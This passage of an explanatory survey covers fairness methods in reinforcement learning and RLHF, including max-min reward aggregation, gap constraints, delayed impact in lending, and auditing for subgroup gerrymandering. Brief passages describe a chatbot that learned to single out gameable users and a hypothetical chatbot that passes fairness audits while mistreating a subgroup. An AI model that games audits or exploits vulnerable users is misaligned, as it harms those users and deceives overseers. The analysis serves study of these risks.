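Cousins and colleagues show that the first approach is manageable when the planner knows how the world works. The planner chooses how often to take each action in each situation, and every group's average outcome is a weighted sum of those frequencies. Standard optimisation methods can therefore find the best frequencies for any concave welfare function, such as the Gini function or max-min.

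### When the welfare function changes

A year after a company has trained its system, a regulator might require it to give more weight to the worst-off group. Cousins and colleagues designed a learner called E4 for the extreme case, where someone may choose a new welfare function at every step.

E4 first repeats each action in each situation until it has reliable estimates of what every group receives and what happens next. When it has enough information, it proposes a policy; otherwise it keeps exploring. Because it stores separate estimates for each group, it can plan for a new welfare function without collecting new data. With high probability, every policy it proposes is close to the best for the current welfare function, and the total number of exploratory actions stays below a fixed limit. That limit grows very slowly with the number of groups, but roughly with the square of the number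 of situations. This makes the method impractical for a chatbot, where almost every conversation is a new situation.

The learner has to explore broadly. Suppose one action gives group A 1 unit, another gives group B 1 unit, and a third gives each group 2/3. If the two groups took turns controlling the learner, each would soon settle on its favourite action, and neither would try the third action often enough to learn its value. Cousins and colleagues also warn that exploratory actions could hurt some groups more than others.

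### Adjusting a policy that is already trained

Retraining a large system is expensive. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, leave the trained policy $\pi$ untouched and change the probabilities of its actions while it runs:

$$\pi'(a\mid s,R)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{\lambda Q(s,R,a)}.$$

$R$ records what each group has received so far, $Q$ estimates how much an action will add to welfare, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The record matters because the same action can be fair or unfair depending on the past. Giving the next unit to B is fair if A has received 10 units and B has received 2, but unfair if those totals are reversed.

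The method estimates $Q$ from recordings of the original policy, with a few random actions mixed in. The stated goal is fairness in average outcomes, but the proof covers the average welfare of individual runs. For a Gini welfare function, this average is never higher than the welfare of the average outcomes, so it is a cautious substitute.

The table gives results for PPO, a widely used training algorithm, in two simulations. One has three kinds of resource to collect and the other has four crops, which stand in for groups of people.

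| Simulation | Method | Total reward | Worst-off | Best-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | Ordinary training | 290.0 | 0.03 | 262.6 |
| Four rooms | Adjusted afterwards | 296.5 | 0.22 | 208.1 |
| Four rooms | Trained on Gini | 280.1 | 57.1 | 146.0 |
| Harvest | Ordinary training | 700.3 | 0.01 | 700.2 |
| Harvest | Adjusted afterwards | 804.1 | 0.03 | 723.5 |
| Harvest | Trained on Gini | 483.1 | 52.1 | 203.5 |

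The adjustment made outcomes less unequal overall and raised the total, but it did almost nothing for the worst-off. It can only reweight actions that the original policy already takes, so a policy that hardly ever visits one crop is hard to improve this way. Training on the Gini function helped the worst-off far more, but it lowered the total by 3% in one simulation and 31% in the other. In the simpler conservation simulation, however, adjusting the policy afterwards protected the weaker species at least as well as training on the Gini function.

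A fair objective also needs a learner that can optimise it. When the researchers trained A2C, another standard algorithm, on the same Gini function in the harvest simulation, one crop supplied 613.3 of the 613.5 total and the worst-off crop supplied nothing. PPO found a much more balanced policy with the same objective. The two algorithms differ in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability, but it fits the two-group example, where the harder-to-serve group gains from a better learner once the reward gives that group enough weight.

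### Protecting minorities in language models

For chatbots, the averaging often happens before reinforcement learning begins, when developers fit one reward model to everyone's preferences. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that the resulting chatbot must fall short of the best one for group $u$ by at least

$$C\,\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u).$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the raters, $\varepsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $C$ depends on the training set-up. A small group with unusual preferences can therefore lose the most.

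Their remedy has two stages. If they don't know who belongs to which group, they start with several reward models and assign each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices. They retrain each model on its own raters and repeat until the groups settle. They then train the chatbot to maximise

$$\min_u\;\mathbb{E}\,[r_u]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r_u$ is the score from group $u$'s reward model and the last term keeps the chatbot close to its starting version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest score and improves the chatbot for that group.

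The test used a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated users with conflicting tastes. The table shows results for one pair of groups. Accuracy is how often a single reward model ranked two answers as the group would. The win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by the group's tastes, chose the trained chatbot's answer over the untrained one's.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
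|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the single reward model did worse than random guessing for the minority. An average weighted by group size would hide this, since it was 68.9%, slightly above the 68.6% for equal groups. The minority's win rate was also below 50%, so training had made the chatbot worse for them than the untrained version. The same happened at 10:1 in the other two pairs of groups. The tests used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little, but the agreement across all three pairs makes it less likely that the result was due to chance.

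Max-min brought the minority's win rate to between 56% and 60% in the three pairs, and the majority's was no lower than with the 10:1 chatbot. That comparison overstates the method's benefit because Chakraborty and colleagues trained their separate reward models on evenly split users. Compared with a single reward model trained on an even split, max-min raised the second group's win rate by 8, 2 and 3 points.

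### Later versions for small minorities

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as its share of raters shrank, and that it had to make up about 20% of raters before results approached parity. A reward model trained on very few people's choices is unreliable, and raising an unreliable score doesn't necessarily help those people.

The new method learns what the groups have in common from everybody's data and uses each group's own data only for the differences. In an experiment with film reviews, both groups liked short texts, but the minority mainly wanted positive ones. With a minority share of 1%, the method raised the minority's average score from 0.590 to 0.687, compared with 0.808 for a chatbot trained on the minority's true preferences. On mathematics problems, the method did better when the minority made up 10% of raters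 or less, but worse at 15% and 20%, so sharing data is most useful when a group has too little of its own.

*MPO* (2025) argues that balancing competing goals in MaxMin-RLHF can make training unstable, and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute. It proposes combining the groups' preferences after training instead.

Other researchers have looked for a compromise between averaging and max-min. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares ways of combining scores when each group keeps its preference data private and sends only its scores to a central server. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, develop the approach further. Their method tracks each group's recent average score $h_g$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives the group the weight

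$$\alpha_g=\frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_k e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}}.$$

If two groups have averages of 0.8 and 0.6, the second gets 88% of the weight. The first gets the other 12%, whereas under max-min it would get none.

Researchers trained models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters to match how people in different countries or demographic groups answer survey questions. The worst-served group's score was up to 28% higher than with averaging, and overall scores were higher than with max-min in most configurations. The target answers were another model's predictions of the survey results.

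### Finding the groups and measuring their interests

All these methods require dividing people into groups. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the developer knows each rater's group. Chakraborty and colleagues' method can infer the group, but someone must choose the number of groups in advance. A group's score is an average, so if a company puts all elderly customers in one group, the score could rise while those with dementia lose out. People who never give feedback still have no score.

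Scores from separate reward models may not be comparable. Adding 5 points to all of one model's scores doesn't change the preferences it predicts, but it can change which group appears worst off. Max-min then directs training towards the wrong group unless the scores are on a common scale. Srewa and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their scores all measure closeness to a group's survey answers.

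Sorting people by preference is particularly risky when some of them reward harmful answers. Suppose the lender's gameable customers rate a loan endorsement 8 and debt advice 3, while everyone else rates them 2 and 8. As before, a chatbot that can't tell customers apart gets its best average rating by always giving debt advice if few customers are gameable. Under max-min, its best policy is to endorse loans in 45% of conversations, which gives both groups an average rating of 5.27. The fairer way of combining the ratings leads to more harmful answers because the ratings don't reflect the gameable customers' interests.

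Choi and colleagues limit gaps between groups when they train the reward model. They also consider using a language model to infer a person's group from the prompt. This reduces the need for records of group membership, but a wrong guess could assign a person the wrong group's score.

### What max-min can cost everyone else

Max-min can require large sacrifices for small gains. Suppose the factor that makes B harder to serve in the two-group example were 99 instead of 4. The plain sum would give A 9.95 and B 0.10, while max-min would give each of them 1. A would lose almost nine units so that B could gain 0.9. Cousins and colleagues object more generally that if a group is difficult or impossible to satisfy, a max-min learner may serve only that group, to everyone else's detriment.

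Weng gives a more extreme case in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, where max-min ranks an outcome in which everyone gets 1 above one in which one person gets 0 and everyone else gets 100. The usual refinement, which compares the second-worst-off when the worst-off are tied, gives the same ranking because there is no tie. With ten people and weights that halve at each rank, the Gini function scores the first outcome 1 and the second about 50.

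The Gini function avoids the extreme sacrifice, but it may do little for a group that is much harder to serve. In the example with a factor of 99 and weights of 2/3 and 1/3, A receives 9.80 and B only 0.20. Which result is better depends on what is at stake. A large sacrifice by A may be justified if it gives B access to emergency care, but it would be hard to defend if B only gets slightly faster replies from a chatbot. Cousins and colleagues argue that algorithm designers should not make this choice themselves, and should ideally leave it to society, governments and the people affected.

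## Fairness methods that limit gaps between groups

Some fairness methods keep the administrator's reward but rule out policies that leave one group too far behind another. For example, a regulator may have no power to tell a lender what to maximise but could still limit the gap between groups of applicants. An early method compares individual decisions, while most later ones compare how whole groups fare over time.

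### Never favouring a worse action

In 2017, Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues proposed a rule for hiring, lending and similar decisions, in another paper called *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the long-term reward of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The learner must then satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a)\ge Q^*(s,a')\;\Rightarrow\;P(a\mid s)\ge P(a'\mid s).$$

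One fairness rule would bar a firm from favouring applicants from one background over another unless hiring them benefited the firm more in the long run. It applies from the first decision, because an algorithm allowed to be unfair while it learns could badly mistreat the people it learns from.

This strictness makes learning very slow. A learner that doesn't yet know which of two actions is better has to choose them with equal probability. Jabbari and colleagues construct a row of situations in which one action moves a step forward and the other goes back to the start. Every situation gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1. If the last reward is 0.5, both actions are equally good everywhere, so a learner that has never reached the end must choose between them at random at each step. With 20 situations, it needs 19 forward moves in a row, which takes about a million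 steps on average. A learner without the fairness constraint could get there in 19. In general, the time needed to get close to the best policy can grow exponentially with the number of situations.

A looser rule lets the learner favour an action that is only slightly worse than another. Learning time then grows much more slowly with the number of situations, but still exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$, which measures how far ahead the learner looks. With two actions, the exponential factor $2^{1/(1-\gamma)}$ is about 1,000 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and about $10^{30}$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

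The rule also takes the reward as given, so it does not protect people from an unfair one. In the earlier casino example, free bets earn most from problem gamblers, so a casino that protected them by favouring casual players would break the rule. Even with a reasonable reward, the rule allows what the paper calls conditional discrimination, in which a firm can favour group A whenever A's applicants are better but choose at random whenever B's are better.

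### Putting a limit on the gap

Most later methods measure each group's welfare separately and solve

$$\max_\pi R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |W_A(\pi)-W_B(\pi)|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $R$ is the administrator's reward and $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap allowed. Satija and colleagues (2023) take this approach, according to Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*. It matters that $W$ measures the group's own interests. Many fairness methods instead equalise the decision-maker's utility from each group, which for a lender could mean earning the same profit from both.

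To enforce the limit, a learner can subtract a penalty $\nu$ for each unit of gap and adjust $\nu$ as training goes on:

$$\nu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\nu+\eta\,(\text{gap}-\varepsilon)\big).$$

The penalty rises when the gap is above the allowed limit and falls when the gap is below it, and $\eta$ sets how fast the penalty changes. The table shows the effect in the earlier two-group example, where the reward is $a+b$ and both groups start at 3.

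| Penalty | A | B | Gap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.94 | 2.24 | 6.71 | 11.18 |
| 0.2 | 8.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 11.00 |
| 0.455 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.6 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 0.00 | 8.94 |

With a limit of 2 on the gap, the penalty settles at about 0.455, and B gains instead of losing. If the reward were $a$ alone, which gives B no weight, the same limit would lead to the same outcome, (6, 4), but the penalty would have to reach 0.727. A company that kept the penalty fixed at 0.455 would leave B with 1.92, so an adjustable penalty is useful when nobody knows how unfair the reward is.

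Yin, Raab and colleagues, in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (2023), use this kind of update for a learner that has to practise on a real population. They prove that, under certain conditions, the total shortfall in reward and the total excess unfairness both grow no faster than the square root of the number of training rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves the bound on the average violation. One condition is that the population's reactions follow a simple linear structure, which they acknowledge is often false. Their total also lets a round below the unfairness limit offset one above it, which does not help the people who were treated unfairly.

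### When a fair decision does harm later

Anyone who limits the gap between groups must choose when to measure it, and a lending example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a lender gains 1 unit when a borrower repays and loses 4 when the borrower defaults. Repaying raises the borrower's credit score by 75 points, and defaulting lowers it by 150. These invented figures give the following averages.

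| Chance of repaying | Lender's profit per loan | Change in borrower's score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 70% | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 50% | −1.5 | −37.5 |

Suppose 60% of applicants in group A have a 90% chance of repaying a loan and the rest have a 50% chance. In group B, which makes up a tenth of all applicants, 10% have a 90% chance, 20% have a 70% chance and the rest have a 50% chance. A lender that only wants profit approves only applicants with a 90% chance, and B's average credit score rises by 5.25 points. If a regulator requires equal approval rates, the most profitable way to comply is to approve 60% of each group. Half of B's borrowers then have only a 50% chance of repaying, and B's average score falls by 4.5 points. Approving 30% of B would have raised its average score the most, by 6.75 points.

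Liu and colleagues identified this problem in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). They showed that a fairness rule applied to a single round of lending can lower the scores of the group it is meant to protect, and can sometimes be worse for that group than lending purely for profit. In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues simulated such effects over many rounds of lending and other decisions. They had to use simulations because the effects soon become too complicated to work out with formulas.

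### Accepting a loss now for a fairer population later

A loan to an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying would help the applicant on average but lose the lender money, so a lender that looks only one loan ahead will turn the applicant down. Suppose, though, that anyone who repays has a 90% chance of repaying each later loan. The first loan loses 0.5 on average, but in the 70% of cases where the borrower repays, two later loans earn an average of 0.5 each, so the lender makes 0.2 overall. A learner that can plan three loans ahead will therefore approve people whom a less capable learner would reject.

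Yin and colleagues tested learners that plan ahead on simulated populations in which people become more or less likely to qualify depending on how the system treats their group. Each learner set a separate approval threshold for each group. Its reward counted approvals of qualified people, and a fairness term penalised unequal approval rates. A short-sighted system with the same two aims let the groups' qualification rates drift apart, and it had to violate equal approval more and more over time. The learners that planned ahead raised qualification rates in both groups, so they eventually approved more qualified people too.

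In one of these populations, generous approvals made people less likely to qualify later. The planning learner rejected some qualified applicants in the early rounds so that the population would be better qualified afterwards. The early losses fall on those applicants as well as on the lender. Yin and colleagues recognise that such losses may be hard to justify to the people affected, and that testing the approach on a real population would raise ethical problems.

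Greater capability still helps a disadvantaged group in this case, where the reward allows it. A lender rewarded for approving qualified people gains when more people qualify. A casino has no similar reason to want its customers to recover from their losses, so planning further ahead could make the casino more harmful.

### Levelling down

A gap limit can be met by making one group worse off without helping the other. Suppose a company has two policies to choose from, one that gives A 9 and B 3, and one that gives A 4 and B 3. A gap limit of 2 rules out the first, so A loses 5 and B gains nothing. This didn't happen in the two-group example because cutting A's benefit freed resources for B.

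A poor policy can look fair by some measures. *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) simulates a system that divides six units of attention among ten sites where incidents could occur. Sites that went unwatched became more dangerous. Under a simple rule that always watched the sites where incidents were most likely, incident rates rose sharply. Yet the share of incidents discovered differed less between sites under this rule than under two of the three reinforcement learners trained with PPO, both of which kept incident rates down.

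Blandin and Kash tried to prevent levelling down by rewarding the groups' welfare as well as equality between them. In a lending example, let $y_0$ and $y_1$ be the two groups' long-run credit scores. Apart from a constant, the learner maximises

$$\lambda_D\,(\text{profit})+\lambda_Q\,(y_0+y_1)-\lambda_F\,|y_1-y_0|.$$

If $\lambda_Q$ and $\lambda_F$ are equal, the last two terms sum to $2\lambda_Q\min(y_0,y_1)$, because the sum of two numbers minus their difference is twice the smaller one. The learner therefore maximises a mixture of profit and the max-min welfare function. In the example where one policy gives outcomes of 9 and 3 and the other gives 4 and 3, these two terms have the same total for both policies, so levelling down does not increase it.

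Equal weights also guarantee that the disadvantaged group does no worse than under the policy that maximises profit alone. No other policy earns more profit, so the learner will only switch to one that keeps the lower of the two groups' scores at least as high. The disadvantaged group had the lower score to begin with, so its score cannot fall. The better-off group can still lose, but, ties aside, only if the disadvantaged group gains.

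Other weights give weaker guarantees. If $\lambda_Q$ is larger than $\lambda_F$, at least one group avoids harm, but it may not be the disadvantaged one. If $\lambda_F$ is larger, both groups can lose, unless the profit-maximising policy already treated them equally, in which case neither loses.

The guarantee is weaker than its name suggests because it compares the result with what a profit-maximising system would do. In the two-group example with a reward of $a$ alone and both fairness weights set to 0.1, the learner gives B about 0.50. A purely selfish learner would give B zero, so B suffers no harm in Blandin and Kash's sense, even though B started at 3. They extend the guarantee to other starting policies, but only if the administrator's utility does not rise, and raising that utility is the most likely reason for a company to install a better system.

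The proof also assumes that the learner finds the best policy. If it can miss the best score by up to $e$, the disadvantaged group may lose up to

$$\frac{(1+\lambda_D)\,e}{\lambda_Q+\lambda_F}.$$

The possible loss is $e$ when all three weights are 1, and $10e$ when the two fairness weights are reduced to 0.1. A more capable learner strengthens the guarantee, but a company weakens it by giving fairness little weight.

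Blandin and Kash compared their method with an equal-opportunity constraint in a tiny simulation, where a lender makes two decisions and credit scores range from 0 to 2. The constraint required similar average scores among applicants who began with a better than even chance of repaying. It lowered both groups' scores in all three versions of the simulation. In one version, the lender deliberately made poor decisions about the advantaged group to bring its scores down. The constraint failed partly because it ignored everyone who started out unqualified. Their method, with equal weights of 1, raised both groups' scores in all three versions at a small cost in profit. However, it handles only two groups and requires a measure of welfare that the administrator can observe.

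### Outcomes that the lender never sees

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this can badly distort a fairness measure. Equality of opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval whatever their group. If the lender checks this only among people it accepted, the approval rate is 100% in both groups, and the measured gap is always zero. For other measures, a learner can shrink the apparent gap by accepting similar people from each group and rejecting the rest. An administrator could also do this on purpose.

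One lending method trains a second model to predict whether rejected applicants would have repaid. These predictions are least reliable for people unlike anyone the lender has accepted, so the method gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones and encourages the lender to approve some riskier applicants to learn about them. It also aims for half the permitted gap between groups, to leave room for prediction errors.

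The table shows results from a lending simulation in which the lender started with funds of 1,000. The gap is the difference between groups in approval rates among people who would repay.

| Method | Gap (percentage points) | Lender's funds |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 38 | 1,625 |
| Yu and colleagues' method, accepted applicants only | 37 | 1,627 |
| Yu and colleagues' method, all outcomes known | 5 | 1,157 |
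| Valdrighi and colleagues' method | 3 | 1,246 |

The fairness method that used data only from accepted applicants behaved almost exactly like a lender that ignored fairness. The new method removed nearly all of the gap without knowing the missing outcomes, but the lender's gain fell by about 60%. In a simulation of school admissions, none of the methods got the gap below the target of 5 percentage points. The gap was 12 points with the new method and 15 with a learner that ignored fairness. The new method also requires every kind of applicant to have some chance of acceptance, although in lending it still met the target when the researchers made the lender reject the riskiest applicants.

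### What causes the gap

Two groups' scores can diverge for reasons that have little to do with whom a lender approves. In *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, Lear and Zhang (2025) separate these causes by comparing the real policy with two hypothetical ones. Suppose group A's average score rises by 10 points and group B's by 4, a gap of 6 points. The first hypothetical policy rejects everybody. If a gap of 2 points remains under that policy, those 2 points come from the environment, such as differences in how the groups' credit scores change over time.

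Next they let people's scores change as under the real policy, but at each step they count only the gain a rejection would have brought. If the gap is now 3, the extra point is a delayed effect, because earlier loans have moved people into positions where their scores grow at different rates. The remaining 3 points are the direct effect of the loans.

Lear and Zhang trained lenders in simulations based on real loan data, with a penalty on the total gap between groups. Training changed the direct effect much more than the delayed effect. An administrator who saw the total gap shrink might therefore think the problem was disappearing, even though the delayed effect had hardly changed. Lear and Zhang also added a penalty for treating people differently when a loan would benefit them equally. This reduced the direct effect further but tended to lower profits.

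Another causal approach is to test whether a decision would have been different if the same person had belonged to another group. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a programme for reducing opioid misuse. Each week, a learner chose whether a patient got a short automated call, a longer automated call or a call from a counsellor. If Hispanic patients tend to report less pain for cultural reasons, as earlier research suggests, a learner could underestimate their need for counsellor calls.

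The method estimates what each patient would have reported as a member of the other group. If a patient's pain score is higher than the scores of 70% of comparable patients in their own group, the estimate is the score with the same rank in the other group. The learner then receives both scores for every patient, so its decision no longer depends on the patient's group, apart from errors in the estimates.

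In data from 207 patients, switching a patient's ethnicity changed 46% of decisions when the learner had access to ethnicity. Removing ethnicity from the data lowered this only to 17%, because pain scores still carried some of the same information. Zhang and colleagues' new method lowered it to 10%. Switching a patient's sex changed 6% of decisions when sex was removed from the data, slightly fewer than the 9% with the new method. The comparison may favour the new method, because Zhang and colleagues used it to estimate the switched decisions, which nobody can observe.

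Making the policy fairer appeared to barely reduce its value. In the ethnicity comparison, its estimated value was 57.26, the same as for the learner that knew patients' ethnicity. But choosing calls at random scored 56.92, so close that these data are little help in judging how much fairness would reduce value when good decisions matter more.

### The price of a gap limit

The price of fairness is the share of the best possible reward that an administrator gives up to meet a fairness limit. In the two-group example with the reward $a+b$, the price is 10.6% for a gap limit of 2 and 20% for a limit of zero. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) studies the worst case for a lender that must keep the groups' average scores close together. It proves that in a single round of lending, a strict limit can make the lender give up nearly all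 of the best possible reward, even if the groups are almost identical.

For example, suppose the groups have the same average score, but 1% of group A are profitable borrowers and nobody in group B is. Lending to them raises A's average and creates a gap between the groups. Limiting that gap to nearly zero therefore prevents almost all profitable lending, although the groups differ in only 1% of their members.

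Over many rounds, a lender can close the gap between groups while giving up almost no profit. Jabbari and Wang consider a lender that approves everyone whose score would rise on average with a loan, including people who are unprofitable at first. Scores have a maximum, and under the paper's assumptions most of these borrowers in both groups eventually reach it. The gap then closes, and the lender profits from reliable customers. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, this policy reduced the gap and earned more than a lender that maximised short-term profit and two that explicitly limited the gap.

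Yu and colleagues found something similar in a lending simulation from D'Amour and colleagues. Most lenders with a fairness requirement earned more than those without one, apparently because they made more loans. But in the simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, the same method reduced the lender's gain by three-quarters when the lender knew all the outcomes. The effect of fairness requirements on earnings evidently depends heavily on how borrowers respond to loans and how much a default costs, so a favourable result in one simulator is weak evidence about a real lender.

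Jabbari and Wang's main theorems also leave out the borrowers who matter most when a reward is unfair, because they assume that a loan that is profitable for the lender never lowers the borrower's score on average. Suppose the lender in the earlier example holds collateral, so that a default costs it only 1 unit instead of 4. On average, a borrower with a 60% chance of repaying now earns the lender a profit of 0.2 and loses 15 points of credit score. The paper calls such borrowers extractive candidates. The theorems don't show that patience will make fairness inexpensive for a lender that makes its money from them.

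## When the administrator does not want to be fair

Welfare functions and gap limits help only if an administrator adopts them. A casino that profits from problem gamblers has no reason to give those gamblers extra weight, even with a better algorithm for doing so. Fairness research can counter a deliberately unfair reward only if somebody outside the company uses it, such as a regulator, a court or a customer's lawyer.

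### Fairness on the decision-maker's terms

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, raise a deeper objection. Common definitions of fairness, they argue, accept the decision-maker's goal and check only whether the decision-maker pursues it evenly. In their model, a decision-maker selects people for a job, a college place or a stay in jail so as to maximise

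$$\mathbb{E}[W(M-c)],$$

where $W$ is 1 for people who are selected and 0 for everyone else, $c$ is the cost of selecting someone, and $M$ is the person's "merit". Merit here means whatever the decision-maker cares about. For an employer it might be productivity. For the casino it would be the amount that a customer is going to lose.

One popular definition of fairness, predictive parity, requires the people selected from each group to have the same average merit. If each person either has merit or doesn't, and the decision-maker can predict this perfectly, simple profit-seeking always satisfies the definition because everyone selected has merit. For example, a casino that sent free bets only to customers who were certain to lose would satisfy predictive parity.

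Better prediction can therefore improve a fairness score while leaving people worse off. Suppose that 60% of applicants in group A and 80% in group B would be productive, and that an employer profits from hiring anyone with more than a 50% chance of being productive. If the employer knows only each applicant's group, it hires everybody and fails the test, because 60% of its hires from group A are productive, compared with 80% from group B. Once it can predict productivity perfectly, it passes, because all its hires are productive. But 40% of group A and 20% of group B now miss out on jobs they would have got, so the two groups are no longer hired at the same rate.

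Kasy and Abebe estimated a similar effect using data on COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 64% of Black and 60% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Perfect predictions would raise both figures to 100%, which is fair by this definition. Average jail time would rise by about 13 days in each group, and the difference between the groups would stay at about 23 days. For these estimates, Kasy and Abebe assumed that nothing outside the recorded data influenced both the scores and the time in jail, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

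Gap limits based on a group's own welfare avoid part of this objection, since they don't depend on what the administrator values. They still leave open who gets to choose the reward, which is Kasy and Abebe's main concern. Narayanan (2025) is even more sceptical, arguing in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people.

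Fairness research can still help when the administrator does not want to be fair, because it gives outsiders something to measure. Kasy and Abebe offer a way to infer from a company's decisions whose interests those decisions favour. Suppose that passing a case to a human adviser costs the support company $10 and saves a customer $30 in group A or $40 in group B. If the company passes on only A's cases, it is acting as if a dollar for A were worth more than 33 cents to it and a dollar for B less than 25 cents. An auditor can work this out without seeing the reward function, but needs to estimate what each customer gains. That is difficult because the easiest way to do it is with randomised tests, which the company runs and keeps to itself.

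### Passing the test without treating people fairly

Once outsiders start measuring fairness, an unwilling administrator has a reason to satisfy the measure with as little effort as possible. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a rule that selects only Black men and white women. If race and gender are evenly and independently distributed, the rule selects half of each race and half of each gender, yet it never selects a Black woman. Such a rule can arise by accident as well as on purpose.

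A small example suggests how greater capability could make such gaming easier. Suppose the support company wants to discourage refund claims, but some customers complain publicly when it tries. The invented figures below give the company's average gain from discouraging one claim, for four groups of equal size.

| Customer | Company's gain per claim |
|---|---|
| Older, needs an interpreter | +$8 |
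| Older, no interpreter | −$6 |
| Younger, needs an interpreter | −$6 |
| Younger, no interpreter | −$1 |

A regulator requires the company to discourage older and younger customers equally often, and to do the same for customers who need an interpreter and those who don't. A chatbot that can recognise only age would gain $2 by discouraging a pair of older customers, one who needs an interpreter and one who doesn't. But the age rule would require it to discourage younger customers too, which would lose money overall, so it discourages no one. A chatbot that can recognise both traits discourages every older customer who needs an interpreter and every younger customer who doesn't, gaining $7 for each such pair. It discourages half of each age group and half of each language group, so the company passes both tests. The rules protected older customers who need an interpreter from the weaker chatbot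 but not from the stronger one, and they gave the stronger one an incentive to mistreat younger customers who don't need an interpreter.

The obvious remedy is to test combinations of traits. But 18 yes-or-no traits can be combined in more than 262,000 ways, and Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case. In practice, ordinary machine learning can often find it. The auditor trains a program to predict from people's traits how the system will treat them, and wherever the program succeeds, it has found a subgroup that the system treats differently. Kearns and colleagues then let an auditor and a learner take turns, with the auditor finding the worst violation and the learner correcting it. This worked on real data with 18 protected traits. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises later evidence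 suggesting that standard fairness methods often pass for single traits while failing for combinations of them.

Capability can thus help the auditor as well as the administrator, provided that the auditor gets the data. Two gaps remain for vulnerable users. The first is that the definition multiplies a subgroup's share of the population, $\alpha$, by the difference in its treatment, $\beta$, and requires

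$$\alpha\beta\le\gamma.$$

With a limit $\gamma$ of 0.01, a system could treat 2% of users worse by 50 percentage points and still pass. Another problem is that somebody has to list the traits. An imperfect system can't treat every conceivable subgroup equally, because the people it gets wrong are themselves a subgroup. Gameable users may have no listed trait in common, and the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to identify them by their favourite colour.

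### Removing one bias and getting another

A company can also correct the bias that outsiders measure and end up with a different one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a reward model and took points off for long answers, since reward models tend to favour length. Raising the penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens (short pieces of text), as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence in its answers, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the drop. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy.

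This happens because developers usually check a corrected reward on a fixed set of answers, but training moves the model towards answers outside that set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on the fixed set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that has shifted the bias elsewhere or made the answers worse, even if the auditor knows the true reward. Auditors can tell the difference by testing the answers the model gives after training and tracking several possible biases at once. Of the 30 published correction methods they surveyed, none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it.

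The experiment didn't compare groups of users, so we can only infer its relevance to unfairness. For example, if a developer stops a reward model from marking down a dialect, training might still favour mainstream speakers through a related feature of style. A stronger optimiser should find more of these substitutes, for the same reason that it finds more loopholes, but this has yet to be shown. Lamparth and colleagues saw the problem even under moderate optimisation but didn't vary the model's capability in the training experiment, and Kearns and colleagues didn't study capability either.

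### A fairness target that Meta had to meet

Meta's advertising system shows what can happen when an outside authority imposes a measure. In 2022, Meta settled allegations of discriminatory advertising with the US Department of Justice and agreed to change how it delivers housing ads. For each ad, it compares the groups that saw the ad with the groups that could have seen it:

$$\text{variance}=\tfrac12\sum_g\left|\,\text{eligible share}_g-\text{delivered share}_g\,\right|.$$

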